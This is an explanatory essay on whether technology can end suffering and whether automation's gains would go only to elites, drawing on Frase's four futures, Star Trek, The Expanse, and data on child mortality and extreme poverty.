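# Can technology end suffering and bring about utopia, and what if only elites gain?

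## What it would mean for technology to end suffering

Economists, philosophers, technologists and novelists have all written about whether technology can end suffering and bring about an extremely good society. Optimists expect machines to make so much, and medicine to cure so much, that hunger, drudgery and disease disappear. Pessimists expect the same machines to enrich the few who own them, or to add to suffering that nobody counts. The optimists' hope goes back at least to the 1850s, when Karl Marx wrote the notebooks later published as the *Grundrisse*. He imagined that once capitalism had ended, automation would cut necessary labour to a minimum and free everyone for art and science.

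The most prominent advocate of this hope today is Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* that Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots would produce so many goods and services by 2036 that money would stop mattering. Hilotin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that, at the White House that September, Musk called an "age of abundance" the most likely outcome, with a "universal high income" and better medical care for everyone in the world than the executives in the room could get. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed that money would stop mattering, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg interprets Khosla as separating the problem of making the abundance from the problem of distributing it fairly. The optimistic forecast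 contains at least four claims.

### Four claims

1. Technology could reduce suffering.
2. It will do so by default.
3. It will lead to a lasting utopia.
4. Everyone will share in it.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

The easiest claim to accept is that technology could reduce suffering. Surgeons used to cut into conscious patients, and anaesthetics ended that. But a drug relieves pain only if someone makes it, pays for it and gets it to the patient, and inventions can also do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale) says that technology has plausibly raised the average quality of human life but has also enabled massive increases in suffering, above all through the factory farming of animals.

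Suffering will fall by default if it falls as people pursue profit, comfort and safety, with no special effort to reduce it. Ben West argues for something close to this in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*. He reasons that a few shoppers pay extra for chocolate made without slaves, while no comparable group pays extra for chocolate made with them, so slavery should disappear from the trade once machines can grow cocoa nearly as well as people do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* is more pessimistic, giving a probability of about 70% that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it reduces. That number is one writer's judgement and doesn't take happiness into account. Someone could accept it and still believe that technology can reduce suffering, because the disagreement is over what people will do with that capability.

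Suppose, then, that suffering does fall by default, century after century. A lasting utopia, meaning a society about as good as a society can be and able to stay that way, does not follow, because the civilization may end. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* works through a simple model of how this could happen. Let q(t) stand for the quality of life in year t, and let T be the last year before the end. The total from now on is

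q(1) + q(2) + … + q(T).

Now let progress jump ahead by one year, so that people next year live as they would otherwise have lived the year after. If the end comes from outside on a fixed date, an asteroid for instance, people simply get better years in place of worse ones. But if progress itself brings the end, perhaps because some level of knowledge puts a fatal weapon within reach, then the end arrives a year sooner too, and the total becomes

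q(2) + q(3) + … + q(T).

This is the same sum without its first term. If the missing year was worth living through, the total is lower, and so is the average over the original span, even though life was better in every year while the curve was rising. Nobody knows whether progress sets the end date in this way, but the model shows that steady improvement can still end badly, however long it has lasted.

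A utopia might also last but exclude most people. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the AI company Anthropic, proposes an economic framework meant to ensure that AI's financial benefits are "broadly shared", which would have little point if abundance led to sharing on its own. Sharing doesn't require abundance either, since a poor society that is nowhere near utopia can divide its small gains equally.

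### Suffering, and whose it is

Suffering is experience that is bad for the one who has it, such as pain, misery or fear, though some philosophers deny that it has to be felt. Michael Brady's *Why we should be experientialists about suffering* (2025) adopts an existing division of theories of suffering into three kinds. Feeling-based theories identify suffering with aversive sensations. Value-based theories add a condition about what the person cares about. In Brady's own version, a person suffers when they have an unpleasant feeling and, at the same time, a desire not to be having it. Objective theories don't require experience. Jennifer Corns, who holds one, defines suffering as significant disruption to a person's agency, so someone whose colleagues are secretly plotting against them may already be suffering without knowing it.

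Corns can appeal to ordinary speech, in which people "suffer" a huge financial loss as readily as a headache. Brady replies that a shoreline can also suffer erosion, which no objective theorist wants to count as suffering. The definition affects how to read economic evidence. If a financial loss were itself suffering, income statistics would measure suffering directly. On the experiential definition, low income is a cause or sign of suffering, so a rise in income does not show how much suffering remains.

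The severity of the suffering also matters, since a literal end to suffering would include an end to boredom and stubbed toes. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) describes a family of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, and notes that even these are usually concerned with severe suffering rather than discomforts. A world without torture, famine and untreated agony would achieve most of what anyone is asking for, even if people still had toothaches.

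Some definitions of suffering also determine, unintentionally, who can suffer. The physician Eric Cassell tied suffering to a perceived threat to the intactness of the person. Critics object that newborn babies, who have no such conception of themselves, would then be unable to suffer. Brady's weaker requirement would include infants and many animals, since Brady suggests that a creature that can want warmth can presumably also want an unpleasant feeling to stop. The most doubtful candidates are digital minds, which would be computer systems that have experiences, if such systems are possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that some theories of consciousness allow digital minds to suffer, but that this position is controversial. The four claims don't specify whose suffering counts, so two people who agree on every fact about human welfare may still disagree about whether a century went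 well if only one of them considers the suffering of chickens.

### Average, total and worst off

Even with the line drawn, there are at least three ways to measure the suffering inside it: by the average per being, by the total across all beings that can suffer, or by the condition of the worst off alone.

When a population changes, average and total suffering can move in opposite directions. Suppose 20% of a population of one million suffer badly, which is 200,000 people. If the population grows tenfold while the share who suffer badly halves, one million people will suffer badly. If each of them suffers about as much as sufferers did before, average suffering will have halved but total suffering will have risen fivefold. An optimist could accurately say that a person's chance of a terrible life had halved, and a pessimist that there were 800,000 more terrible lives. Total suffering falls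 only if the share who suffer badly shrinks by a larger factor than the population grows, so tenfold growth would require the share to fall from 20% to below 2%.

Measuring suffering by the worst-off person can give a different result from both the total and the average. Suppose a hundred patients each rate their pain at 5 out of 10. A new treatment frees ninety-nine of them from pain but, through a rare side effect, leaves the last at 8. The total drops from 500 to 8 and the average from 5 to 0.08, but the worst-off patient is in more pain than anyone was before.

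None of the three measures is obviously the right one. Average suffering can fall without relief for anyone who suffers, if many contented people are born. Total suffering falls when fewer beings exist, and it is zero on an empty planet, so ending suffering is a different goal from creating a utopia. A measure that counts only the worst off gives no credit for helping anyone else. All three measures are zero if nobody suffers. Short of that, a claim that technology "reduces suffering" is incomplete without a measure and a list of the beings included. For example, the 70% estimate about space colonization concerns total suffering, so a reader who cares about the average could accept it and still be optimistic.

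### Abundance and ownership

Post-scarcity is a condition in which ordinary goods can be made for everyone with almost no human labour. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* summarizes one such scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, in which AI does all economically valuable work at close to zero cost. Some things would still be scarce, because machines need energy and raw materials and cannot make more seafront land. Abundance would not amount to utopia either. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, observes that an end to scarcity and work already belongs to the shallower conceptions of utopia, and that Bostrom goes on to ask what people would do once almost nothing they did was useful.

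Under this definition, goods *can* be made for everyone, but not everyone necessarily gets them. In *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, a Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung interview about his book *Four Futures*, Peter Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, treats abundance and equality as independent. He calls abundance with equality communism and scarcity with equality socialism. Abundance with hierarchy is "rentism", in which owners use intellectual property rights to restrict access to goods that would otherwise be plentiful. The name comes from economic rent, which is income from controlling access to something, beyond what is needed to get it supplied. Scarcity with hierarchy is "exterminism", in which the rich use technology to protect themselves from a damaged climate and from a mass of suffering former workers whom they no longer need. Frase says these futures are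 deliberate exaggerations, and they carry no probabilities. They show that a forecast of abundance leaves open whether a society will be equal or hierarchical.

On Frase's account, the other depends on who owns the robots, a line that the New Statesman highlights in its discussion of the book. In this debate, the elite is the small group that owns or controls the productive technology, or the state that commands it. Including the state matters because a government can direct machines it does not own, and a shareholder who owns them may have no say in how they are used. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a member of this elite, warned in a January 2026 essay of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" for a powerful few with outsize political influence, Fortune (2026) reports. He and Anthropic's six other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

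Wages link most people's incomes to the economy's productivity. The labour share is the fraction of total income paid to people for their work, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. Workers' income is the labour share multiplied by total income, so a large enough fall in the share can leave workers no better off when total income rises.

### What "only elites gain" can mean

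People who fear that only elites will gain may mean that most people will gain, but less than the elite, that they will gain nothing, or that they will end up worse off than before. A hypothetical economy illustrates how much these outcomes differ. Its total income is 100, of which 60 goes to workers, and automation then triples the total.

| Outcome for workers | Total income | Labour share | Workers' income | Owners' income |
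|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Gain less than owners | 300 | 40% | 120 | 180 |
| Gain nothing | 300 | 20% | 60 | 240 |
| End up worse off | 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 |

Average income triples in every row after the first, so we can't use the average to distinguish these futures. The labour share also falls in all of them, which makes a falling share weak evidence that workers are getting poorer. When total income triples, workers get poorer only if their share drops below a third of its old level, in this case from 60% to under 20%.

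The table assumes a fixed population, stable prices, workers who own no capital and a government that redistributes nothing. It also covers only income, and suffering may not change in step with income. A worker whose pay hasn't changed might suffer less because a cheap drug now cures a painful disease, or more because they have lost a job that gave their days some purpose.

If workers double their income while owners more than quadruple theirs, the workers may have a serious grievance about fairness or political power, but they are richer than before. If workers gain nothing, the promise of shared abundance has failed, though nobody is poorer. The dystopian possibility, that most people end up worse off, needs a much stronger argument than the others. Its proponents have to show that pay falls in absolute terms and that cheaper goods do not make up the difference. They also have to explain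 why nobody corrects the loss. In the last row of the table, owners could give workers back the 30 they lost and still keep 240, six times what the owners had at the start.

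## Star Trek and The Expanse as pictures of two futures

People who argue about who would gain from abundance often cite two science fiction series. *Star Trek*, which Gene Roddenberry created for American television in the 1960s, depicts a future Earth where nobody is poor. *The Expanse* is a series of nine novels, also adapted for television, that Daniel Abraham and Ty Franck published between 2011 and 2021 under the joint pen name James S. A. Corey. In it, people have settled the solar system, but billions of them are poor. Scott Santens presents the two futures as a choice in *The Expanse's Basic Support vs. Basic Income*: "Do we want Star Trek? Or do we want The Expanse?"

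### The Federation

In the *Star Trek* series set in the 24th century, Earth is part of the United Federation of Planets. Its people have replicators, which make food, tools or almost any other object on request, and apparently unlimited energy to run them. Yanis Varoufakis's essay *Star Trek* (2025) retells a 1988 episode in which a starship crew thaws out Ralph Offenhouse, a 20th-century businessman who at once wants to call his bankers. Captain Jean-Luc Picard tells him that humanity has eliminated hunger, want and "the need for possessions". Offenhouse answers that it was always about power, not possessions.

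People in the Federation still work, but for reasons other than money. Captain Benjamin Sisko's father runs a Creole restaurant in New Orleans because he loves to see his neighbours enjoy the food, and according to Varoufakis, he charges nothing.

Star Trek's writers never settled how the Federation's economy works, and some characters do use money. Fabius Maximus (2018) describes Rick Webb's reading, in which the Federation is a market economy so productive that its government can easily pay everyone a high basic allowance, although an ordinary person still can't have a starship. Whether goods are free or people receive a generous allowance, nobody has to work to live.

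### Earth and the Belt

*The Expanse* takes place a couple of centuries from now. The United Nations governs an Earth of 30 billion people that has survived a near-fatal ecological collapse. In WBUR's *Is the rise of AI the best argument for universal basic income?* (2023), Franck says that AI and automation have made most jobs there obsolete. People without work live on Basic Assistance, or "Basic". Abraham says it provides enough food to stay alive, clothes that may be made of paper, minimal health care, and a roof, though perhaps not in the city you would choose.

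Basic includes no money. Franck says this distinguishes it from a universal basic income, which gives people cash and treats them as adults who can decide how to spend it. Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, checked the novels and found that people on Basic get ration credits for government-approved goods and may not earn anything on top. Santens contrasts this limit with a basic income, which sets a minimum that people can add to.

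Getting off Basic is hard. Anyone who wants to go to college must first work for two years, starting at 16. In the television series, a man who treats the sick in the streets of New York says he joined the waiting list for vocational training at 17 and is still on it at 52. Abraham told Syfy that people like him may have learned a great deal, but that the professions protect their accreditation as medieval guilds did. The Federalist's *Is 'The Expanse' A Utopia Or Dystopia?* quotes a passage from the second novel that divides this Earth into "the engaged and the apathetic". The man on the waiting list doesn't fit that division, and the UN leader Chrisjen Avasarala also rejects it, saying that the unemployed are not lazy and that the government can't give them enough opportunities.

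Some 50 to 100 million Belters live farther out, in the asteroid belt. They mine the ice and metals that Earth, Mars and the space stations depend on, and they build the ships. Most work for corporations from the inner planets for little pay. Generations of low gravity have left Belters with long, brittle bones, so they cannot live on Earth even if they can afford the trip.

### A contrast with too many differences

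Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, helped rescue *The Expanse* from cancellation. In 2019 he also proposed that a trillion people could one day live in colonies orbiting Earth, among them "a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins". Jacobin's *Jeff Bezos and His Billionaire Space Fantasy*, published that year, finds this ironic. It argues that Bezos and Elon Musk both assume humanity will have settled its social conflicts before it leaves Earth, an idea they may have picked up from *Star Trek*. But the billionaires would bring along the capitalism that *Star Trek*'s Federation has abandoned. Jacobin therefore considers *The Expanse* the more realistic guide to what they would build, a society that would be bad for anyone without great wealth or high rank.

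The comparison can't prove that much, because the two worlds differ in how much there is as well as in who gets it. The Federation has replicators, while the Earth of *The Expanse* has no replicators, a damaged climate and more than three times today's population. Its people may be poor because a few corporations and officials take too much, or an equal division among 30 billion people might still leave everyone on something like Basic. The Federation's comfort might likewise come from its politics or from its machines.

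*Star Trek* itself offers a better comparison, between societies that all have replicators. In a 2023 conversation between two writers on the series, Una McCormack and Manu Saadia, McCormack wonders whether giving the Cardassians half a dozen industrial replicators would have stopped their empire from occupying the planet Bajor to strip-mine it. Saadia replies that the Cardassians already have replicators. So do the Ferengi, a species devoted to profit, who use them to sell goods that cost almost nothing to make. Saadia concludes that the Federation's free access is a political choice, and Varoufakis similarly says that everything depends on property rights and the struggles over them.

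The Cardassians are a slightly ambiguous example. McCormack notes that a writer who wants to explain their mining has to suppose that replicators need massive amounts of power, so the Cardassians may be short of something after all. The Ferengi are a clearer example because no shortage explains their behavior.

### Anti-Star Trek

In *Anti-Star Trek* (2010), Peter Frase imagines a society that has Star Trek's replicators and free energy, and asks how people could have both and still live under a system of "money, profit, and class power".

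The answer begins with patents and copyrights. Frase borrows an example from the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine. Someone who sells you a cup of coffee can't tell you how to drink it, but the owner of an idea can control what you do with your own copy of it. In anti-Star Trek, a company sells you a replicator under a licence that forbids you to make another one. Each time you make something, you pay a fee to whoever owns its pattern. When Picard orders Earl Grey tea in this world, he pays the company that holds the copyright on hot Earl Grey. The tea costs almost nothing to produce, so most of the fee is economic rent.

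To pay these fees people need an income, and the replicators have abolished physical production as a source of jobs. Frase can think of four kinds of work that would remain:

- Designers create new patterns. But one pattern serves everyone, so few designers are needed, and firms can pick through the work of unpaid enthusiasts and buy the best of it.
- Lawyers fight over infringements, increasingly with software that files lawsuits in bulk.
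- Marketers persuade people to license one firm's patterns over another's, since customers have too little money and time for all of them. Data mining and AI take over part of this work too.
- Guards enforce the licences. Frase takes the term "guard labor" from the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev, who use it for the work of protecting property claims, as opposed to producing anything. Here it includes watching what people make at home, until robot police can do it.

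Frase doubts that all four together could employ a whole society. The result is a shortage of demand, as fewer and fewer people can pay the fees on which the owners' profits depend. One remedy is to tax the owners and give the money to consumers, but each owner would like the others to pay.

For example, suppose 100 companies each put $1 million into a fund for consumers who have no other income, and the consumers spend it all on licences, divided equally among the companies. Each company gets its $1 million back. If one company refuses to pay, the fund holds $99 million and every company receives $990,000, including the one that contributed nothing. Refusing is better for each company whatever the rest do, but if they all refuse, nobody can buy anything. Frase considers two alternatives to the tax. The government could print the money, but the inflation would take wealth from the owners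 indirectly, so they would resist that too. Consumers could borrow, but that would only delay the crisis.

The example also exposes a weakness in Frase's argument. Frase says the owners' own interest would require some redistribution, but even when every company pays, together they only get back what they put in. It is unclear why they would run such a system when they could replicate whatever they wanted. Frase takes up this question in a later essay, which P2P Foundation Wiki's *Four Futures* excerpts at length. One possible answer is that no owner holds enough patterns to live on. The owner of the apple pattern can make apples but needs fees to pay for everything else. The other is that the owners want to keep their power over people, which is what Offenhouse told Picard. The second answer matters more to anyone worried about elites, because a desire for power doesn't go away when goods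 become cheap.

Enforcement may be harder than Frase allows. One reader objected that a few people making unlicensed replicators could create general disregard for the law. Exponential growth supports this objection. If one unlocked replicator makes a copy of itself every day, and every copy does the same, there will be more than 8 billion replicators after 33 days. To prevent this, the guards would have to catch nearly every unlocked replicator early, or the owners would have to control something that a replicator can't copy, such as the energy supply.

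### Hanson's objections and Frase's reply

The economist Robin Hanson defended the society that Frase had meant as a warning. He made three objections in *Why Hate Anti-Star Trek?*, a July 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

First, replicators need matter and energy, which are finite. Even an ideal communist *Star Trek* would have to limit what each person uses, and would need lawyers and guards to enforce the limits. Second, better designs are the main source of long-term value in both societies, so the people who create them deserve payment. Frase objects to the unequal classes that might follow, but Starfleet, the Federation's exploration and defence force, is hierarchical, and its large budgets come at the expense of private ones. Hanson accuses Frase of simply preferring the inequality of government hierarchy to the inequality of voluntary trade. Third, Frase underestimates how many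 jobs design could provide. A single pattern may take little labour, but finding a good one means searching a vast space of possibilities, testing candidates, working out why they fail and trying again, which could absorb "practically unlimited labor".

Frase (2011) answered within days in *Anti-Star Trek Revisited*. Frase accepted that resources would be finite, but said the thought experiment had left this out on purpose, to isolate what abundance alone would change. Frase also argued that the Federation's economy makes Starfleet's adventures possible but doesn't require its ranks, which exist because there are hostile aliens to fight.

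Frase spent longest on how designers should be paid. Paying them for their contributions would mean rewarding them when they come up with something good, whereas in anti-Star Trek they collect a fee every time anyone uses it. Frase saw no efficiency argument for these fees, and so inferred that Hanson thought creators had a moral right to them. Frase objected that ideas build on earlier ideas, that several people often invent the same thing at once, and that every inventor relies on a peaceful and educated society. After a reader pointed out that Hanson supports intellectual property for its useful effects, Frase added an apology at the top of the post. That leaves a narrower, more practical disagreement over the minimum designers must be paid to do the work, beyond which any payment is rent.

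Frase's reply doesn't address the objection about jobs, which is the most damaging of the three because the whole crisis of demand depends on work running out. Hanson is right that people could always look for better designs. But they can only make a living that way if someone pays them, and nobody will if a machine searches better for less. The later essay suggests that computers might one day take over some of the inventing. So Hanson's objection holds as long as people are worth hiring as designers, but fails under transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

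### The four futures

Frase's scheme of four futures allows for Hanson's point about finite resources because it also covers societies where goods stay scarce. The two series fit into the scheme as follows.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism: the Federation | Rentism: anti-Star Trek, the Ferengi |
| Scarcity | Socialism: neither series | Exterminism: *The Expanse* comes nearest |

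Even Frase's communism has losers of a kind, because respect and reputation are positional goods. People value having more of them than others do, so no replicator can make enough for everyone. Money now buys most other kinds of standing, but Frase hopes for many separate status hierarchies, so that a famous musician could not turn fame into political influence.

Under socialism people still have replicators but lack the energy and materials to run them freely. Everyone has a right to consume an equal share of resources and may trade parts of that share. Neither series shows this future, but it would help us most in understanding *The Expanse*, because it is roughly what Earth could look like if the same resources were distributed more fairly.

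In exterminism, the rich can buy off the workers they no longer need, hide from them behind walls and drones, or kill them. Frase thinks the first two options are unstable because people who receive something will demand more, and walls may fail. In *The Expanse*, Earth only buys people off, but the industrialist Jules-Pierre Mao infects a station of 1.5 million people with an alien organism as an experiment.

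In a review also excerpted on the P2P Foundation Wiki, Anthony Galluzzo objects that Frase assumes total automation without arguing for it. He says Frase treats today's 3D printers as early replicators, although a printer only shapes material that somebody has to extract first. He adds that automating everything would take far more energy and raw material from a planet already under strain. If so, the technology that is supposed to move a society into the top row of the table could push it into the bottom row.

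### Two ways to lose

*Four Futures*, Frase's original essay in Jacobin, openly begins by "assuming that problem away", meaning the problem of how to manage labour. Because the scheme leaves no human labour to manage, it has no place for the Belters, who are poor even though their world badly needs their labour.

Mason Wong's essay on the economics of *The Expanse* says that the companies and colonial authorities tie the miners' access to air and water to their work, and quotes an episode from the first novel. Anderson Station distributes supplies to about a million Belters, and an official there adds a 3% surcharge to shipments. Just under 50,000 of those people have no money to spare, and 3% of a month is about one day, so they might have to go without air for one day a month. Most find some way to cope, but 170 of them take up arms, seize the station and throw the official out of an airlock.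 The authorities put down the revolt with much bloodshed. The surcharge is a very pure form of economic rent, since the official supplies nothing extra in return.

Nobody wants the labour of people on Basic, so nobody overworks them or profits from their work. They still suffer from bad housing, untreated illness and decades of waiting. In the television series, some live in shanties by the sewers and drink the water in summer.

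The two groups also have different means of defending themselves. Earth elects its government, so the unemployed majority has at least a formal say, but it can't go on strike. The Belters are effectively stateless, but they can stop the flow of ice and metal, and their political movement, the Outer Planets Alliance, began as something like a labour union. Robots that could mine asteroids would end the Belters' dangerous work but also their bargaining power. Unless the Belters owned the robots or had gained a vote by then, they would be in the position of people on Basic, but without Basic itself, which exists only on Earth. Forecasts that elites will gain therefore need to distinguish exploited workers from unwanted ones, because higher wages help the exploited, but the unwanted need income or ownership that doesn't depend on a wage. The novels are not evidence of how automation affects pay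 in real economies.

### The case for The Expanse as an optimistic story

Some admirers, however, see *The Expanse* as optimistic. Noahpinion's *What makes an "optimistic" vision of the future?* quotes the economics writer James Pethokoukis, who calls it moderately optimistic. People on its Earth live to 123 on average, ships cross the solar system quickly, voters choose the head of the world government after televised debates, and robots have not taken all the jobs. On the podcast Faster, Please!, the critic Peter Suderman tells Pethokoukis that the series is optimistic without being utopian. In Suderman's view, grand plans in the series nearly always fail, and progress comes from small, shifting alliances of people who want something and build it.

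Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, proposes three tests for an optimistic future: material abundance, broadly shared prosperity and power, and the ability of human effort to improve things. *Star Trek* passes all three. *The Expanse* fails the test of abundance, because the Belters are poor and Earth is overcrowded. Smith gives it credit for human effort and partial credit for shared prosperity and power, since democracy eventually wins and the heroes leave their society in somewhat better shape.

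Much of this is fair, and it corrects Jacobin's picture of unrelieved misery. But the evidence consists mainly of averages and of what the civilization as a whole can do. People can live 123 years on average and still wait 35 years for training. Total suffering could also be higher than today even if the average had halved, since Earth has more than three times as many people. And the claim about jobs is hard to reconcile with Franck's statement that most of them are obsolete. Suderman and Smith's argument about the direction of change is stronger, because a society can be bad for most people and still be improving. We can't predict how the Belters' grandchildren will live from the Belters' poverty or growing political strength alone.

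### What fiction can and cannot establish

Vector's *Universal Basic Income in Science Fiction* (2020) describes science fiction as a way to stage, repeat and criticize thought experiments about policy. A story used this way can refute a claim that something must happen. For example, anti-Star Trek, if it is coherent, is a counterexample to the claim that abundance must make people equal. This holds even if nobody ever builds a replicator, because the claim is about what follows from abundance.

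Stories also expose assumptions that a forecast can leave unstated. Saadia calls the replicator a theoretical construct that lets *Star Trek* avoid awkward questions about where resources come from and who digs them up. The same questions apply to predictions that robots will make everything nearly free. Basic shows that "everyone will be provided for" could describe either the comfort of Picard's Earth or a life in which people are given paper shirts.

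A story can't show how likely its future is. Writers choose their futures for dramatic reasons, and Pethokoukis quotes the novelist Michael Crichton on why they so often choose grim ones: "If you imagine a future that's wonderful, you don't have a story." Saadia says that *Star Trek*'s writers kept bringing scarcity back because they could not make drama without it. The large number of fictional dystopias is therefore no evidence that a real one is coming. Authors also don't have to get their numbers right. Pethokoukis and Smith both think the overpopulated Earth of *The Expanse* is unrealistic, given how far birth rates have fallen. Santens reads the novels as giving jobs to half of Earth's people, while Hawk Ostby, who helped create the television series, told Syfy that there was one job for every 10,000 people. The plot works equally well with either figure, though they differ by a factor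 of 5,000.

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. Anti-Star Trek requires that machines can make nearly everything, that owners can enforce their licences, that too few new jobs appear, and that the owners block redistribution. If each of these had a 70% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 24%. At 40% each, it would be under 3%. Frase does not try to estimate these chances, and his essay gives no reason to prefer one set of numbers to the other.

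## Has suffering fallen as technology advanced?

Nobody has measured suffering over the centuries, so historians and economists use indirect signs, chiefly child deaths and extreme poverty. Both have fallen enormously. Since 2006 the polling company Gallup has also asked people around the world how they felt the day before, and the feelings they report have got worse. None of these figures includes animals, and farmers now kill about ten times as many land animals each year as there are people.

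### Child deaths

In most past societies, about half of all children died before they grew up, according to estimates collected in Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019). Sweden set up the first national office for population statistics in 1749, and its records show that 40% of children born in the following decades died before they turned 15. Skeletons from Iron Age Mallorca, and from southern Peru two thousand years ago, suggest a figure close to half. Studies of hunter-gatherers give an average of 49%, though nearly all the groups studied are modern and may have lived differently from people in prehistory.

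Arithmetic supports these estimates. If every couple has four children who all survive and have families of their own, the population doubles each generation. Couples in the past usually had more than four children, yet the population barely grew, so a large share of their children must have died young.

Today about 4% of children die before age 15. Most of the decline is recent, since one child in four still died in 1950, and it has reached every country. Niger has the highest rate, at 15%, while several rich countries have rates of only 0.3%.

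Death rates are closely connected to suffering, though they don't measure it. Children who die of infections are usually in pain or distress first, and their parents grieve. In one Bavarian village in the late 18th century, married women had between five and six children on average and saw almost three of them die.

According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, and the death rate for that age group was 60% lower than in 1990. The decline has slowed, from 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5% a year since. At the current pace, halving the rate would take about 46 years, compared with about 18 at the earlier pace.

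Child mortality has improved both on average and in total. A newborn's risk of dying is much lower, and the number of child deaths has more than halved since 2000, the World Health Organization and its partners report in *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). But the worst off have not gained, because a child who starves today is no better off than one who starved in 1750. The same announcement estimates that more than 100,000 young children died directly of severe malnutrition in 2024.

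### Extreme poverty

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices in each country. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) estimates the share of people below that line since 1950 and projects it to 2050. The World Bank's *Poverty* overview gives the number of extremely poor people for 1990 and 2026.

| Year | Share of people in extreme poverty | Number of people |
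|---|---|---|
| 1950 | about 60% | about 1.5 billion |
| 1990 | about 43% | 2.3 billion |
| 2026 | about 10% | 811 million |
| 2050, if countries stay on their present paths | about 15% | about 1.4 billion |

The estimate for 1950 is uncertain because few countries ran household surveys then, so Mahler had to work backwards from economic growth. If it is roughly right, the share of people in extreme poverty fell between 1950 and 1990, but their number rose by some 800 million because the population grew. Since 1990 the number has dropped by almost two-thirds. It is projected to return nearly to its 1950 level by 2050, though the share would be only a quarter of what it was in 1950.

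China and India account for most of the fall in extreme poverty since 1990. According to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*, China went from a billion extremely poor people in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and India began a similar decline about a decade later.

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that the global extreme poverty rate has not changed since 2019, and that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000–13 had continued. China has already ended extreme poverty, so further reductions must come from other countries, and more than half of the extremely poor now live in countries where poverty has risen over the past decade.

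Population growth makes further progress harder. Countries with high rates of extreme poverty are growing by nearly 2.5% a year, five times as fast as the rest, so the global poverty rate could rise even while the rate in every country fell. For example, suppose two countries have 100 million people each, and half the people in one are extremely poor while nobody in the other is. Their combined poverty rate is 25%. If the poor country then doubles its population and cuts its poverty rate to 45%, it has 90 million poor people, and the combined rate rises to 30%.

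For the people at the bottom, the gains since 1990 look small. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* shows that average daily consumption worldwide rose from $13 to $22, while the average among the extremely poor rose from $1.80 to $1.95 and has declined over the past decade. This comparison understates the gains of the poor, because people who escape extreme poverty no longer count toward the group's average. If one person lives on $1 a day and another on $2.90, their average is $1.95. If the second person's consumption rises to $3.10, that person no longer counts as extremely poor, and the group's average drops to $1 although nobody has become poorer. Hundreds of millions of people have left the group like this. Those who remain still have very little, and growth elsewhere hasn't helped them much.

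### Pinker's argument

*Enlightenment Now* (2018), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, makes the best-known case for progress from trends like these. Its dozens of graphs show that people live longer, eat better, earn more and die less often by violence than their ancestors did. So many measures have improved together, and for so long, that luck is a poor explanation. Pinker credits people's use of reason and science to improve one another's lives, and expects further gains if they continue. He warns that progress isn't automatic and that people can lose it if they abandon the ideas that produced it.

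The case that human deprivation has fallen is very strong for the average person but weaker for totals. Pinker's earlier book, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), argues that violence has declined, but Baumann (2017), a writer on risks of future suffering, points out that its claim about military deaths is per head of population. Industrial technology also gave armies chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and the means to fight total war. The number of battle deaths may therefore have risen even if Pinker is right about the rate.

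Pinker credits both technology and the institutions that put it to use. Comparing periods shows the importance of technology. For thousands of years, societies with very different rulers, religions and family customs all lost about half their children. They cared, but for almost two thousand years European surgeons' most common operation was bloodletting, which hurt patients and made them worse. People put up with it because they had nothing better. If good institutions alone could have saved the children, some society would presumably have done so.

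Differences between countries today show how much institutions matter. Anyone with money can buy vaccines and antibiotics in any country, yet a child in the country with the highest under-five mortality is 57 times as likely to die before the age of five as one in the country with the lowest. Fragile and war-torn countries have a quarter of the world's births and half of its under-five deaths. UNICEF projects that 27.3 million children will die before the age of five by 2030 if present trends continue. If every country had the average mortality of rich ones, the figure would be 9.9 million, which is 17.4 million fewer deaths without any new invention.

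The evidence on poverty is similar. The World Bank attributes most of the decline to economic growth but says growth is not enough without infrastructure, education and working institutions. Mahler examines 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050. Of these, 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption, and seven suffer from all three. This is only a correlation, and poverty may also cause conflict and corruption, but it is consistent with the very different results among countries that had access to the same technology.

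We can't sensibly assign technology and institutions percentages of the credit, because each multiplies the other's effect. If a vaccine prevents 90% of deaths from a disease among children who receive it, and clinics deliver it to half of all children, it prevents 45% of the deaths. Neither the vaccine nor the clinics would prevent any of those deaths alone.

### The first farmers

Long-term improvement can hide a period in which a major invention made most people's lives worse. Farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, may have done this. In many regions, archaeologists have found that early farmers were shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them and had more signs of disease in their bones and teeth.

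Height is a useful clue because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. But height also depends on genes, and farmers often descended from different people than the hunter-gatherers they replaced. To try to separate the two causes, Marciniak and colleagues (2022) studied 167 prehistoric Europeans, using their long bones to estimate how tall they grew and their ancient DNA to predict how tall they should have been. Relative to those predictions, early farmers were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than the people who lived before farming. The shortfall shrank over the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages until it had almost disappeared.

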